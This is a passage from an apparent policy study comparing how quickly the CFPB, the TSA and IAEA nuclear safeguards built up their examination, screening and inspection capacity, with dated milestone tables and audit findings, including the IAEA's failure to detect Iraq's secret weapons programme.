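The doubt about the director's recess appointment lasted 18 months, but there is little sign that it slowed the CFPB's work. During that time the agency issued its main mortgage rules, brought its first enforcement cases and examined nonbanks, at the risk that a court might undo those actions. Actions under its inherited powers were probably safer than those under its new powers, because the Treasury had interim authority over only the inherited powers until the Senate confirmed a director, and a recess appointment is not a confirmation.

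Having no director therefore did more measurable harm to the CFPB's start-up than having one whose appointment was disputed. Putting so much authority in one post also left the agency vulnerable later, when a new acting director ordered a halt to most of its work within days of taking over in February 2025.

### The first examinations and the first penalty

On its opening day, the CFPB wrote to the chief executives of the banks it would supervise, telling them that it would combine on-site examinations with remote monitoring (CFPB 2011). These 111 institutions held more than 80% of the industry's assets, according to the Treasury Department's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Outlines Bank Supervision Approach*. Examiners usually started by studying records remotely.

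The CFPB made this start easier by conducting several of its first examinations alongside ones that the banking regulators had already scheduled. It also opened its complaints service in stages, and at first planned to process only credit card complaints. By June 2012 it had received more than 45,000 complaints about a wider range of products.

The CFPB took much longer to finish examinations than to start them. The earliest reports or letters that the inspector general later counted date from May 2012, ten months after the bureau opened. The CFPB may have completed some introductory reviews before then, but those did not lead to a report or letter.

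The CFPB took its first public enforcement action on 18 July 2012, three days short of two years after its founding date. Its examiners had found that call-centre vendors for Capital One, a large bank, pressured or misled customers into buying extras such as credit monitoring when they activated their credit cards. The bank had to refund about $140 million to 2 million customers and pay a $25 million penalty. The case is good evidence that the examinations could uncover real violations. The enforcement action also required the CFPB to have a director, because deceptive marketing fell under one of the powers that the Treasury could not use.

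The CFPB took nine public enforcement actions in 2012, three of which came from examinations. It also privately required banks to fix some problems, so examiners found more than the public cases show.

### From statute to binding rule

The CFPB's rules took effect at very different speeds. The rules it inherited applied from the day it opened. That same month, it issued an interim final rule, which an agency can adopt before taking comments, on certain mortgages with unusual terms. It issued a rule on international money transfers in January 2012. A major new rule usually needs notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which a US agency publishes a draft, takes public comments and answers them before the rule takes effect.

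The most important of the early mortgage rules required lenders to make a reasonable, good-faith check that a borrower could repay. Lenders wanted to know what check would be enough, and the Bureau answered partly by defining a "qualified mortgage", a type of loan that gave them some legal protection.

| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Dodd-Frank Act signed | 21 July 2010 | – |
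| Federal Reserve proposes the rule | 19 April 2011 | 9 months |
| CFPB issues the final rule | 10 January 2013 | Almost 21 months |
| Rule takes effect | 10 January 2014 | 12 months |

The CFPB inherited the Federal Reserve's proposed rule on the transfer date, but still spent another 18 months on it. In May 2012 it reopened the comment period to ask how much litigation the rule might cause. It was also working on rules about mortgage servicing, appraisals, high-cost loans and the pay of loan officers. The vacancy in the director's post probably explains little of the delay, since the Treasury could have used this inherited power.

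Deadlines in the Act seem to have mattered more. The CFPB had until 21 January 2013, 18 months after the transfer date, to finish the rule, and finished with 11 days to spare. If it had missed the deadline, the duty to check a borrower's ability to repay would have taken effect without a rule to explain it, which neither lenders nor the CFPB could have wanted. The Act allowed up to a year before the final rule took effect, and the CFPB gave lenders the full year.

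Under this design, Geithner's choice of transfer date also set the timetable for mortgage reform. If he had taken the full 18 months to open the CFPB, the rules would have been due six months later.

### What auditors found

Auditors looked first at the CFPB's own administration. GAO's *Management Report* (2012) found that many accounting procedures were still in draft at the end of September 2011, and that the CFPB had no agency-wide information security programme. Some users had more system access than their jobs required, and technicians had not always installed security updates on time. Treasury offices ran many of these systems, and the CFPB had wrongly assumed that it did not need to assess the security of systems it did not own. GAO still approved the accounts, and said such weaknesses were not unexpected in an agency's first year.

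The CFPB fixed most of its administrative problems quickly. In a 2011 audit, the consultancy ASR Analytics made 159 recommendations and suggestions on areas such as staffing, technology and complaints. ASR closed all but two of them when it checked again in November 2012.

The examination programme had more persistent problems. The Federal Reserve's inspector general, who also oversees the CFPB, reviewed the programme in *The CFPB Can Improve the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Its Supervisory Activities* (2014). By the end of July 2013, two years after it opened, the CFPB had issued 82 reports and letters from completed examinations, 63 on banks and other deposit-takers and 19 on nonbanks.

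The CFPB missed most of its own deadlines for examination drafts. A June 2012 policy gave regional offices 30 days after an examination to send a draft to headquarters, which then had 30 days to approve it. The regional offices missed their deadline for 59% of drafts, and headquarters missed its deadline for 54 of the 60 it had approved.

These delays created a backlog. At the end of 2011, only one examination had been open for more than 90 days. By mid-2013 there were 98, including several that had been open for over a year. A firm still waiting for its results might not know what to correct, so the delay undermined the main purpose of the examination.

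CFPB officials attributed the delays partly to examiners raising questions that no federal agency had settled before, especially about nonbanks. Each answer would set a precedent, so headquarters put consistency between regions ahead of speed. Some officials also called the deadlines "aspirational" or unrealistic. The explanation about precedents is plausible for a new kind of supervision, but less so for banks, which older agencies had examined for years under many of the same laws.

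The CFPB prioritized consistency but did not always achieve it. The inspector general sampled eight reports and letters and found that staff had changed a standard rating definition in two of them. The definition required no evidence of discrimination, and staff had changed this to no "overt" discrimination. One team had copied the wording from the other's report. The CFPB reviewed its completed reports and decided that no ratings needed to change.

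The CFPB had 319 examiners by December 2013 but had still not finished its programme for certifying them. It told the inspector general that its examination backlog had fallen substantially since July, but part of the fall came from a new way of counting that left out examinations still in fieldwork.

### How far the checks reached

Full coverage is an awkward measure for the CFPB because it chose examinations by risk rather than examining every firm on the same fixed schedule. Each year it picked 120 to 160 "institution product lines" to examine, such as one bank's mortgages or another's deposit accounts. It could examine a bank's mortgages without examining its debit cards.

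Even by a lenient standard, the Bureau had not covered its remit after two years. The 63 results for deposit-takers covered at most 63 of roughly 111 institutions, and fewer if any institution received more than one. The 19 results for nonbanks covered a tiny part of a market with thousands of firms. The dates below therefore give a lower limit on the time needed to reach full coverage.

| Milestone | Date for the CFPB | Time from founding date |
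|---|---|---|
| Founding date | 21 July 2010 | – |
| Opening date | 21 July 2011 for inherited powers | 1 year |
| | 4 January 2012 for new powers, including nonbanks | 17 months |
| First action | First written examination results, about May 2012 | About 22 months |
| | First public enforcement action, 18 July 2012 | 2 years |
| Full coverage | Not reached by July 2013 | More than 3 years |
| Tested effectiveness | Capital One, July 2012: examiners uncovered a large violation | 2 years |
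| | Inspector general's audit, March 2014: late reports and a backlog | 3 years and 8 months |

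## The Transportation Security Administration after 2001

The TSA was founded on 19 November 2001. Within a year, its own employees were screening passengers at 424 of the 429 commercial airports in the United States, and private firms were screening them under its supervision at the other five. It had hired more than 44,000 screeners, about 50 times the staff that the CFPB had after nearly two years. But the speed of its hiring is weak evidence of how fast a new agency becomes good at its job, because nearly two years after its founding the TSA still had little data on how well its screeners could detect weapons.

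### A law full of deadlines

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines were responsible for screening passengers, and most hired private security firms to do it under FAA rules. Dillingham (2003) reported in *Aviation Security*, GAO testimony to the Senate, that staff turnover exceeded 100% a year at most large airports, mainly because the work was badly paid and monotonous. Congress responded to the attacks with the *Aviation and Transportation Security Act* (2001), which President Bush signed on 19 November. The act created the TSA within the Department of Transportation and gave it a series of deadlines.

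| Task | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set qualification standards for screeners | 30 days |
| Write a training plan | 60 days |
| Check every checked bag by some method | 60 days |
| Take over responsibility for aviation security | 3 months |
| Place enough federal screeners at every commercial airport | 1 year |
| Install enough explosives detection machines to screen every checked bag | 31 December 2002 |

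The Act also removed several obstacles that have slowed other new agencies. The head of the TSA could hire, pay and dismiss screeners "notwithstanding any other provision of law". For other staff and for purchases, the agency could use the FAA's personnel and purchasing systems, which were looser than the standard federal ones. It could issue urgent security rules without notice and comment. Until its head took office, the Transportation Secretary could use all the job's aviation security powers, so a vacancy could not delay the TSA as the lack of a director later delayed the CFPB.

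The TSA took over aviation security on 17 February 2002, 90 days after its founding. The Act let the agency take over the airlines' contracts with screening companies, so the existing screeners stayed at their checkpoints while the TSA recruited their replacements. The contracts were worth at least $1.6 billion, according to Fox News. Taking them over gave the TSA nine months to build a workforce without closing an airport.

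### From 12 employees to 44,000 screeners

The TSA became part of the new Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in March 2003. The DHS Office of Inspector General later audited the hiring campaign, and its *Review of the Transportation Security Administration's Management Controls* (2005) counts 12 employees at the start. The first federal screeners went on duty at Baltimore/Washington International Airport on 30 April 2002, but hiring stayed slow well into the summer.

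| Date | People hired |
|---|---|
| November 2001 | 12 employees in the whole agency |
| Mid-April 2002 | About 600 screeners, all in a team that would train others |
| Mid-June 2002 | 1,248 screeners |
| 13 July 2002 | 2,475 passenger screeners |
| 19 November 2002 | More than 44,000 screeners |
| 31 December 2002 | About 56,000 passenger and baggage screeners |

In July 2002, only three airports had fully switched to federal screeners, and the TSA's target for passenger screeners alone was 33,000. Stefani (2002) calculated in *Progress in Implementing Provisions of the Aviation and Transportation Security Act*, testimony from the Transportation Department's inspector general's office, that the agency would have to hire more than 7,600 a month to reach that target. The TSA hired roughly 41,500 people in the next 18 weeks, or about 10,000 a month.

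Planning had taken up much of the first half of the year. When the TSA invited bids for the recruitment work in January, it could tell companies only that it might need 28,000 to 50,000 screeners, or more. It did not give the winning company a schedule of airports until 14 June. By July, the contracts and tests were in place and another 4,000 recruits had accepted offers, so the low headcount that month was a poor guide to whether the campaign would succeed.

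Published totals for the TSA's workforce differ, mostly because they count different people on different dates. The government announced more than 44,000 at the November deadline, before it had finished hiring baggage screeners (Government Executive, *Transportation agency hires 44,000 screeners; union aims for them*). Totals of about 56,000 include the baggage screeners hired by the end of December. About 61,000 people accepted job offers, but some failed the training. The TSA's figure of about 65,000 also covers other staff, including armed air marshals. Berrick (2004), in *Aviation Security*, another GAO testimony, gives more than 55,000 screeners for 19 November, probably because it conflates the two deadlines. Poor records also contributed to the differences. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *A Review of Background Checks for Federal Passenger and Baggage Screeners* (2004) found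 that the TSA's offices, its hiring contractors and the government's central personnel office all had different counts.

### Recruiting and training by contract

The Transportation Department's leaders decided early on that they would meet the deadline whatever happened, and that their own staff could not do it alone. They borrowed executives from private companies and gave most of the work to contractors. Government Executive's *Security Sweep* describes how the process worked:

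1. A small federal standards board wrote the job descriptions and designed the tests in one month. This normally takes a public agency about six.
2. NCS Pearson, a testing company, advertised the jobs, sifted the applications and assessed candidates at temporary centres, often in hotels.
3. Lockheed Martin, the defence company, gave recruits 44 hours of classroom training. The Act required 40.
4. A travelling team, which eventually numbered 3,000, supervised about 60 hours of training at the checkpoint and then moved on to another airport.

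Stefani's office put the average time to build one airport's workforce, through the end of classroom training, at five weeks. Louisville and Mobile took just over three weeks, but they needed only about 200 screeners between them. The three big New York airports needed about 2,300, and three weeks after their assessment centre opened, only 368 people had accepted jobs. Of the New York applicants who completed the first round of tests, 61% failed.

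The TSA made up for the failure rate by testing many people. It received 1.7 million applications and fully assessed about 328,000 candidates. About 129,000 passed, or one in 13 applicants, and the TSA kept roughly half of them in reserve to replace people who left. Only 15% of the old contract screeners passed the new tests, according to a TSA official. The capacity the TSA inherited therefore consisted mainly of working checkpoints, the contracts that kept them open and 1,034 former FAA employees.

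### Machines for checked bags

The deadline for checked bags was harder to meet because it depended on equipment. The TSA planned to use two kinds. Explosives detection systems are large machines that X-ray a whole bag, much like a hospital CT scanner. Trace detection machines are smaller and analyse a swab that a screener has rubbed on the bag.

In July 2002 the TSA estimated that it needed about 1,100 of the large machines and 6,000 of the small ones. It had 215 large and 273 small machines in use. Nearly 60% of those had been installed before the attacks, over almost five years. The TSA had less than six months to install roughly 6,600 more. Stefani's office estimated that the full requirement was at least three times the number of machines at airports worldwide.

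In earlier testimony, also called *Aviation Security*, Dillingham (2002) doubted that manufacturers could build enough of the large machines in time. Many airports also had to alter their buildings to fit the machines, and Congress had provided no specific funding for that. Some security experts suggested sorting passengers by risk and using the best equipment only on the bags of those who might be a threat. That would have required fewer machines, but TSA officials feared it would let more explosives through.

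Equipment delays also affected hiring. An airport with few large machines needs more people to swab and search bags, so the TSA could not determine how many screeners it needed until it knew what equipment each airport would have. During the campaign, its estimates of the total ranged from 60,000 to 90,000.

The day before the passenger deadline, Transportation Secretary Norman Mineta conceded that the TSA would miss the deadline for screening checked bags. *Agency Meets Deadline For Airport Screeners* (Goo, 2002) reported that 10 to 15 airports did not have enough room for the screening machines. A week later, a new law allowed the TSA to give such airports up to another year. By 31 December, the TSA was screening about 90% of checked bags by machine. For the rest, it used dogs, hand searches and bag matching, in which an airline loads a bag only if its owner is on the plane.

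GAO's *Transportation Security Administration* (2003) recorded that the TSA nevertheless reported meeting the deadline. This was defensible, since every bag went through some kind of check and the Act allowed other methods where machines were unavailable. But the deadline was mainly meant to ensure that there were enough machines for every bag, and by that standard the TSA missed it. In February 2004, the TSA was still not screening every bag by machine. All the airports had equipment by then, but some of it was out of service and there were not always enough screeners to operate the rest.

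The TSA worked on both deadlines under the same law and pressure. It could speed up recruitment within weeks by paying for more test centres and trainers, but it had much less control over how fast factories built scanners and airports rebuilt baggage halls. Even so, reaching 90% in under six months, starting with fewer than 500 machines, was a considerable achievement.

### What the speed cost

NCS Pearson's contract began with a ceiling of $104 million and ended at $741 million. The company had expected to hire 30,000 people by testing about 35,000 at its existing offices over 32 weeks. Within a month of signing, the TSA told it to set up about 150 temporary centres near the airports instead, apparently without working out what this would cost. The TSA later roughly doubled the number of screeners it wanted, and delays left the company only about 13 weeks to find them.

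Government auditors found that $298 million of the company's expenses lacked adequate documentation, and they could not say whether the overall cost was reasonable. One centre, at a resort in Telluride, Colorado, cost about $1.7 million and produced 51 screeners for five small airports. When the TSA signed the contract, it had one contracting officer, who was also responsible for several other large contracts. Programme managers told the company to keep working beyond the contract's scope and funding, and the contracting officer did not formally approve the changes until September.

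It is hard to tell how much of this cost was due to speed. A larger workforce and the high failure rate would have raised costs on any timetable. The inspector general could not estimate what recruitment would have cost at the company's own offices. But the audit concluded that the TSA generally made decisions to meet deadlines, with little analysis of costs.

The background checks were a more serious problem, because they were part of the security that the TSA was supposed to provide. It planned to finish two quick checks before anyone started work, one against criminal records and one that included terrorist watchlists. Fuller checks would follow. At the end of May 2003, the position for the 53,505 screeners then employed was:

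| Check | Complete | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints against criminal records | 52,490 | 1,015 |
| First commercial check, including watchlists | 51,935 | 1,570 |
| Second commercial check, of jobs, education and references | 12,429 | 41,076 |
| Full government check | 18,025 | 35,480 |

The two commercial checks overlapped with the government one, and the TSA had stopped giving priority to the second commercial check, so the backlog of those checks mattered less than it looks. The government checks were backlogged because NCS Pearson had never sent on the original forms for over 20,000 screeners. TSA staff discovered the forms in February 2003, when they collected more than 500 boxes of papers from the company.

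About two-thirds of the screeners whose files the inspector general sampled had started work before anyone evaluated the results of even the quick fingerprint check. Some screeners who failed a check stayed on the job for months. The TSA had largely cleared the backlog of checks by October 2003, almost a year after the passenger screening deadline. It also dismissed some screeners by mistake. Of 309 who challenged their dismissal in the spring and summer of 2003, it reinstated at least 129.

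The TSA had also put many screeners in the wrong places. In November 2002 Representative Harold Rogers, a Republican critic of the agency, complained that each screener at the airport in Lexington, Kentucky, checked only four passengers an hour. Congress had capped the TSA at 45,000 employees, but the agency avoided the limit by hiring people on five-year "temporary" contracts. After the deadline it admitted that some airports had too many screeners and others too few, and in 2003 it set out to cut 6,000 posts. Yet when GAO visited 15 of the largest airports, managers at 11 were short of staff. The TSA could therefore appear to have more than enough screeners nationally while busy airports relied on overtime.

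### Could the screeners find weapons?

Inspectors had checked American airport screeners for decades by trying to carry test objects past them. Screeners missed 13% of these objects in 1978 and 20% in 1987, according to GAO's *Airport Passenger Screening* (2003). In tests at 32 large airports that the TSA reported by mid-2002, screeners missed fake weapons almost a quarter of the time. The tests had become more realistic, so the higher miss rates do not by themselves show that screening got worse. Contractors were still doing most of the screening at the time of the 2002 result, so it is weak evidence of how well the TSA's own recruits performed.

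The new screeners received at least 40 hours of classroom training, compared with 12 under the old rules, and far fewer of them quit. These were good reasons to expect them to do better, but in September 2003 GAO found that the TSA collected little information on how well they detected threats. A system that tested screeners by projecting images of weapons onto their X-ray screens had been off since the attacks, and the TSA was only starting to bring it back. The TSA had also not begun the annual proficiency review that the Act required or a full programme of refresher training.

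In February 2004 Berrick told Congress that reviews and covert tests by GAO, the DHS inspector general and the TSA's own investigators had all found continuing weaknesses. The published accounts give too few details to show whether federal screeners were better than the contractors they replaced, though they may well have been. The tests do show that hiring and training the full workforce had not fixed the weaknesses.

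The TSA still had problems more than a decade after it reached full staffing. *Examining Management Practices and Misconduct at TSA* (Roth, 2016) described the results of the inspector general's 2015 covert tests as troubling. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that a more recent classified audit again raised serious concerns.

### Screeners and specialists

Screeners are much easier to hire and train than specialist evaluators. A screener needed a high-school diploma or equivalent experience, good eyesight and hearing, and about 100 hours of training. Millions of Americans could qualify. The tasks were also well understood, so a standards board could design a test for them in a month, and a thousand instructors could teach the same course across the country. A body that needs people to judge reactor designs or AI experiments cannot fix a shortage by testing ten times as many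 applicants, because few people have the skills and nobody can learn them in a week of classes.

The TSA's own specialists are a closer comparison. Its purchasing office had one contracting officer in February 2002, 13 staff in June, and still only 73 by January 2005. The office that handled background checks was also understaffed. Both shortages made it harder to supervise the contractors who did most of the hiring. The borrowed executives could not fill this gap because they had plenty of business experience but little or none with federal contracts.

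The TSA might have hired specialists such as contracting officers sooner if there had been a deadline for them. The Act fully exempted only screeners from hiring rules, and the agency's leaders gave priority to the posts that had a deadline. Even with a deadline, the TSA would have had to compete with other agencies for people with years of experience, and it could not have trained contracting officers in two weeks.

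The table below lists the TSA's dates. Its first action is when its own screeners started work, although contractors had been screening passengers under its authority since February. The last row excludes the 2002 tests, which mostly measured the old workforce.

| Milestone | Date for the TSA | Time from founding date |
|---|---|---|
| Founding date | 19 November 2001 | – |
| Opening date | 17 February 2002 | 90 days |
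| First action | First federal screeners on duty at Baltimore, 30 April 2002 | Just over 5 months |
| Full coverage | Passengers: 19 November 2002 | 1 year |
| | Checked bags, by machine: about 90% on 31 December 2002, still incomplete in February 2004 | More than 2 years |
| Tested effectiveness | Covert tests reported in February 2004: continuing weaknesses | Almost 2 years and 3 months |

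## IAEA safeguards after the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Unlike the TSA, which needed nobody's permission to put screeners in American airports, the IAEA needed each government's consent before it could inspect anything under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Waiting for consent delayed the agency more than hiring or money did. The treaty entered into force on 5 March 1970, but IAEA inspectors had no right under it to enter West Germany's nuclear plants until February 1977, or Japan's until December 1977. Iraq accepted inspection far sooner, in February 1972, and later built a secret weapons programme that the inspectors did not find.

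### A small department with a larger task

Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 to spread the peaceful use of nuclear energy and to check that the agency's assistance was not used for military purposes. Its safeguards work started slowly. According to Grumm's *IAEA safeguards* (1987), the safeguards division had five professionals and two secretaries in 1959, and the first inspection, at a research reactor in Norway, took place in 1962.

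By 1969 the IAEA had a working inspectorate. Sharpe's *Nuclear Safeguards* (1969) reported 34 professional and managerial staff, a budget of $920,000 and safeguards in 29 countries. The safeguards agreements mostly covered particular reactors or shipments of fuel, often supplied by the United States or Canada.

The NPT required much more. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful industries. Inspectors would have to follow uranium and plutonium through fuel factories, reactors and reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used fuel. Sharpe, who ran one of the department's sections, estimated that the IAEA would need about 200 inspectors if the treaty applied in full by 1973.

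The IAEA had the least experience in Western Europe, where it would soon have to inspect some of its largest sites. Fischer, in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997), traces this inexperience to a 1958 agreement that let the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) use its own inspectors to check nuclear supplies from the United States. Japan, by contrast, had more plants under IAEA safeguards in 1970 than any other country.

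### Writing the model agreement

The treaty did not itself let inspectors into any plant. Each state had to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, and the IAEA first needed a standard text to negotiate from. Its Board of Governors, made up of member governments, set up a committee on 6 April 1970. IAEA staff already had a draft, which they had discussed with Finland. The committee met from June, 48 governments took part, and it finished on 10 March 1971. The Board promptly approved the result, a model agreement of 116 paragraphs known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. (Grumm dates the approval to 1970, but Fischer's account of the committee is much more detailed.)

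That was quick, given that the governments disagreed about how much access inspectors should have. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted broad rights of access. West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries without nuclear weapons feared that inspectors would disrupt their plants or take commercial secrets, while the treaty left their American, British and French competitors free of inspection.

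Under the compromise, each state would keep accounts of its own nuclear material and the IAEA would verify them. Japan had proposed that the IAEA check only whether the state's controls worked, but the committee gave inspectors the right to make their own measurements. In return, the industrial countries won tight limits on routine inspections. Inspectors would normally visit only plants the state had declared, and within those plants only "strategic points" agreed in advance. Fischer (2007) wrote that these two limits "proved crucial".

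The model agreement did allow a "special inspection" elsewhere if a state's information was inadequate. The IAEA needed the state's consent, but the Board could insist if it judged the matter essential and urgent.

### One state at a time

The treaty required founding members to begin talks within 180 days, by 1 September 1970, and to bring an agreement into force within 18 months of starting. The deadline for starting talks passed six months before the model agreement was ready. By the end of June 1971 the IAEA was negotiating 29 agreements. Finland's was the first to enter into force, on 9 February 1972, about three weeks before the deadline.

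A state that joined later had 18 months from the date it joined. The table measures five cases against these limits.

| State | Joined the treaty | Agreement in force | Against the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | February 1969 | 9 February 1972 | On time |
| Iraq | October 1969 | February 1972 | On time |
| Euratom states without nuclear weapons | 2 May 1975 | 21 February 1977 | Almost 4 months late |
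| Japan | 8 June 1976 | 2 December 1977 | On time, with 6 days to spare |
| North Korea | 12 December 1985 | 10 April 1992 | Almost 5 years late |

By this measure the Euratom states were only slightly late and Japan was on time, even though both came under NPT safeguards about seven years after the treaty began. The deadlines applied only to states that had joined, and these countries refused to join until they knew exactly what inspections they would face.

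According to Fischer, the Euratom governments were holding out for their own organisation to apply the safeguards, with the IAEA making only spot checks on its work. The IAEA could not accept that, and in April 1973 the two sides signed a compromise under which both would inspect. Japan then insisted on terms as good as Euratom's. Officials justified the special arrangements on technical grounds, which Fischer calls "a convenient fiction", since West Germany and Japan would not have ratified the treaty without those arrangements. After signing, the Euratom states took two more years to ratify, and some then had to change their laws before inspectors could enter.

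Existing inspections reduced the danger of the delay. Euratom was inspecting its members' plants throughout, and older IAEA agreements already covered most or all of Japan's. But the IAEA could not check for itself what was happening in West Germany, whose nuclear programme worried the Soviet Union most.

At the end of 1996, 63 states in the treaty still had no safeguards agreement, and more than 50 of them were overdue. Fischer found that only five of the overdue states had nuclear material or plants that needed safeguards, and other IAEA agreements already covered four of those. He thought the treaty should have let states without nuclear material declare that they had none, sparing both sides a pointless negotiation.

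### From agreement to inspection

After reaching an agreement with a government, the IAEA still had to negotiate a "facility attachment" with it for each plant. This document divided the plant into accounting areas, listed the points that inspectors could visit and usually included an estimate of how many days they would spend there each year. In the Euratom countries, disputes over important attachments lasted until March 1979, two years after their agreement with the IAEA took effect and nine years after the treaty did.

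Routine inspection then worked much like an audit. Inspectors compared the operator's records with the reports the state had sent to the IAEA, and counted, weighed or sampled the material. Between visits they relied on seals and automatic cameras. If the records showed more plutonium than the inspectors found, the difference was called "material unaccounted for". Someone could have removed the plutonium, but measurement errors could produce the same result, especially in plants that handled plutonium as a liquid or powder.

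Some of this effort was wasted because the IAEA and Euratom each insisted on having their own inspectors present for every task. The IAEA found that one fuel factory in the European Union was receiving at least three times as much inspection as a similar one in Japan. In 1992 the two organisations agreed to share the work. The IAEA's inspection days in Euratom countries fell from about 3,000 in 1991 to about 1,200 in 1995, though about 700 of the days saved were due to plant closures.

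### The growth of the inspectorate

Most of the figures below come from Grumm, a former head of the safeguards department. The 1976 figures are from Stieff Research and Development Co.'s *The International Atomic Energy Agency and International Safeguards*, which counted authorised posts and included only inspectors in the operations division. Spending figures are not adjusted for inflation.

| Year | Inspectors | Department staff | Spending | Share of IAEA budget | Sites under safeguards, including minor ones | Inspections |
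|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 40 | 70 | About $1 million | About 10% | About 160 | 172 |
| 1976 | 43 | 138 posts | $6.4 million | 19% | – | – |
| 1980 | 120 | 270 | $18 million | 24% | 717 | – |
| 1986 | 190 | About 440 | $38 million | 35% | 899 | 2,050 |

The number of agreements grew more slowly than the number of sites. By mid-1970 the Board had approved agreements with 32 states, nearly all of the older, partial kind. The IAEA had agreements in force with 48 non-nuclear-weapon states that had significant nuclear activities at the end of 1980, and with 53 at the end of 1986. The extra work came mainly from the size of the new members' industries.

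If the two counts of inspectors are comparable, the inspectorate barely grew in the treaty's first six years and then almost tripled in four. The IAEA knew that Euratom and Japan would come under treaty safeguards, and it spent the early 1970s building up its development and data staff, but it did not have enough trained inspectors when they joined. Grumm admits that for a while recruitment and training could not keep up with the workload. The late entry of West Germany and Japan also hid a staffing problem, because the IAEA would have had about 40 inspectors if they had joined on time.

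Sharpe's figure of 200 inspectors by 1973 also proved much too high, as the IAEA still had only 190 in 1986. The comparison is a little unfair, since he assumed that inspection methods would hardly change, and the model agreement later put more weight on accounts and instruments. The IAEA also carried out more inspections per inspector, rising from about four in 1970 to eleven in 1986.

The IAEA faced recruitment problems that the TSA never did. Few countries had national organisations that did similar work, so the IAEA had to train most recruits itself. It also had to hire from around the world, and the Board had to approve every inspector. Governments could then refuse to admit individual inspectors. The IAEA's director general complained in 1976 that country A might accept an inspector from country B while B refused one from A. An inspector whom several governments had refused stayed on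 the payroll but could not do much of the job.

Equipment caused delays as well. Grumm writes that the instruments on the market were inadequate and that improved devices for measuring nuclear material were not ready for field tests until 1980. The IAEA's first data system, developed between 1971 and 1975, could not handle the volume of reports from the new members.

Money seems to have been a lesser problem at first. Safeguards spending almost quadrupled between 1971 and 1976, and some officials told Stieff that they expected political limits to matter more than financial ones. But in 1985, member states stopped the IAEA's budget from growing in real terms. According to Grumm, budget limits halted the safeguards department's growth before it reached the capacity it thought necessary.

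### Did the inspections meet their goals?

The model agreement called for the "timely detection" of any diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, but it did not put numbers on either term. An advisory group that the IAEA set up in 1975 helped to set them. A significant quantity became 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, roughly what a country would need for its first bomb. Inspectors were supposed to have a high probability of noticing if that much went missing, soon enough for other governments to react. The IAEA therefore carried out routine inspections for several years before it had a clear standard for judging them.

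The same advisory group designed an annual report on how well the inspections had gone. The IAEA officially restricts the report to its own staff and member states, so outsiders cannot easily tell how often it met its goals in a given year. Copies have often leaked, and Fischer complains that critics quoted them selectively. The figures Grumm published for 1986, such as more than 10,000 seals checked and over 1,000 samples analysed, measure how much work the inspectors did, not whether they met the goals.

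IAEA safeguards sometimes failed. In September 1981 the director general told the Board that the IAEA could no longer verify that nobody was diverting fuel from one reactor in Pakistan and one in India. Pakistan had begun making its own fuel, so the IAEA no longer knew how much was going into the reactor. Both countries accepted extra measures within about a year. Neither belonged to the NPT, and the IAEA inspected them under older agreements, but the case shows that it was willing to report a failure and could sometimes get it fixed.

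Large reprocessing plants were a more lasting problem. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study for the US Congress, concluded that ordinary accounting methods could not reliably detect the loss of one bomb's worth of plutonium a year from a plant processing much more than 100 tons of used fuel. Measurement errors at that scale were too large. No plant of that size was under full IAEA safeguards at the time, but Japan was building one. Cameras and seals would help, but their benefit was hard to quantify, according to the study.

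### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq was the IAEA's hardest test. Iraq concluded its safeguards agreement on time, and inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors. After Israel bombed one of the reactors in June 1981, the IAEA (1983) stated in a booklet that Iraq "was abiding by its safeguards obligations" and that the inspections planned for the reactor would have been more than adequate. Iraq apparently began its secret weapons programme in 1981.

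The IAEA learned the extent of Iraq's nuclear programme only after the country's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave IAEA inspectors exceptional powers to search it. In July the IAEA Board declared that Iraq had violated its safeguards agreement, the first time the Board had made such a finding against any state. By the end of October the inspectors had found three separate efforts to enrich uranium and conclusive evidence of work on a bomb.

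Iraq carried out part of its weapons programme at a site that inspectors visited, the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. Safeguards there covered two reactors, fuel stores and a pilot fuel plant, but the centre had more than 80 other structures. Some of these housed important parts of the programme. Routine inspections did not include them because Iraq had not declared any nuclear material there.

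Estimates of how close Iraq came to a bomb vary. The head of the UN commission on Iraq's other weapons thought in 1991 that Iraq could have had enough material for one within 12 to 18 months. A group of weapon designers who studied the captured documents in 1992 reportedly judged that Iraq was at least three years from its first crude weapon. The programme had gone on for about ten years without the IAEA detecting it.

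The safeguards on declared material worked better. By mid-1993 the IAEA had accounted for all the material that had been under safeguards before the war, and Fischer concludes that routine inspections had been good enough to show that Iraq had not diverted a significant amount. But in 1995 it emerged that, during the crisis over Kuwait, Iraq had planned to seize its reactor fuel just after an inspection and make a single bomb from it. Fischer thinks the plan was implausible, but inspectors came only twice a year, so it might have taken them up to six months to notice that the fuel was gone. The IAEA had set that schedule by assessing the two reactors separately, and neither held a significant quantity. Together they held more than 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which under the IAEA's rules would have justified at least four visits a year.

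### Twenty years of failure, or a narrower job?

Many people concluded from Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme that IAEA safeguards had been failing for 20 years without anyone noticing. Fischer considers this verdict too harsh, but he concedes that without the Gulf War, the IAEA might have learned of the programme only when Iraq revealed that it had a bomb.

In the IAEA's defense, it did the job governments had given it. The Office of Technology Assessment, which had no stake in defending the IAEA, agreed that before 1991 member states had implicitly asked it only to make sure that nobody misused known plants and materials. Stieff had already pointed out in the 1970s that the IAEA's statute did not deal with hidden plants, and thought governments had left them out deliberately because searching for them would intrude too far on national sovereignty.

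The drafters of the model safeguards agreement knew that inspectors could miss secret plants. Fischer recalled in the IAEA Bulletin (1997) that IAEA staff had speculated about such plants in the 1960s. They expected intelligence agencies to find them, after which the IAEA could demand a special inspection. But until 1991 governments were reluctant to give intelligence to any international organisation, so the IAEA had no information about where to look, and it had never used a special inspection to look at an undeclared site.

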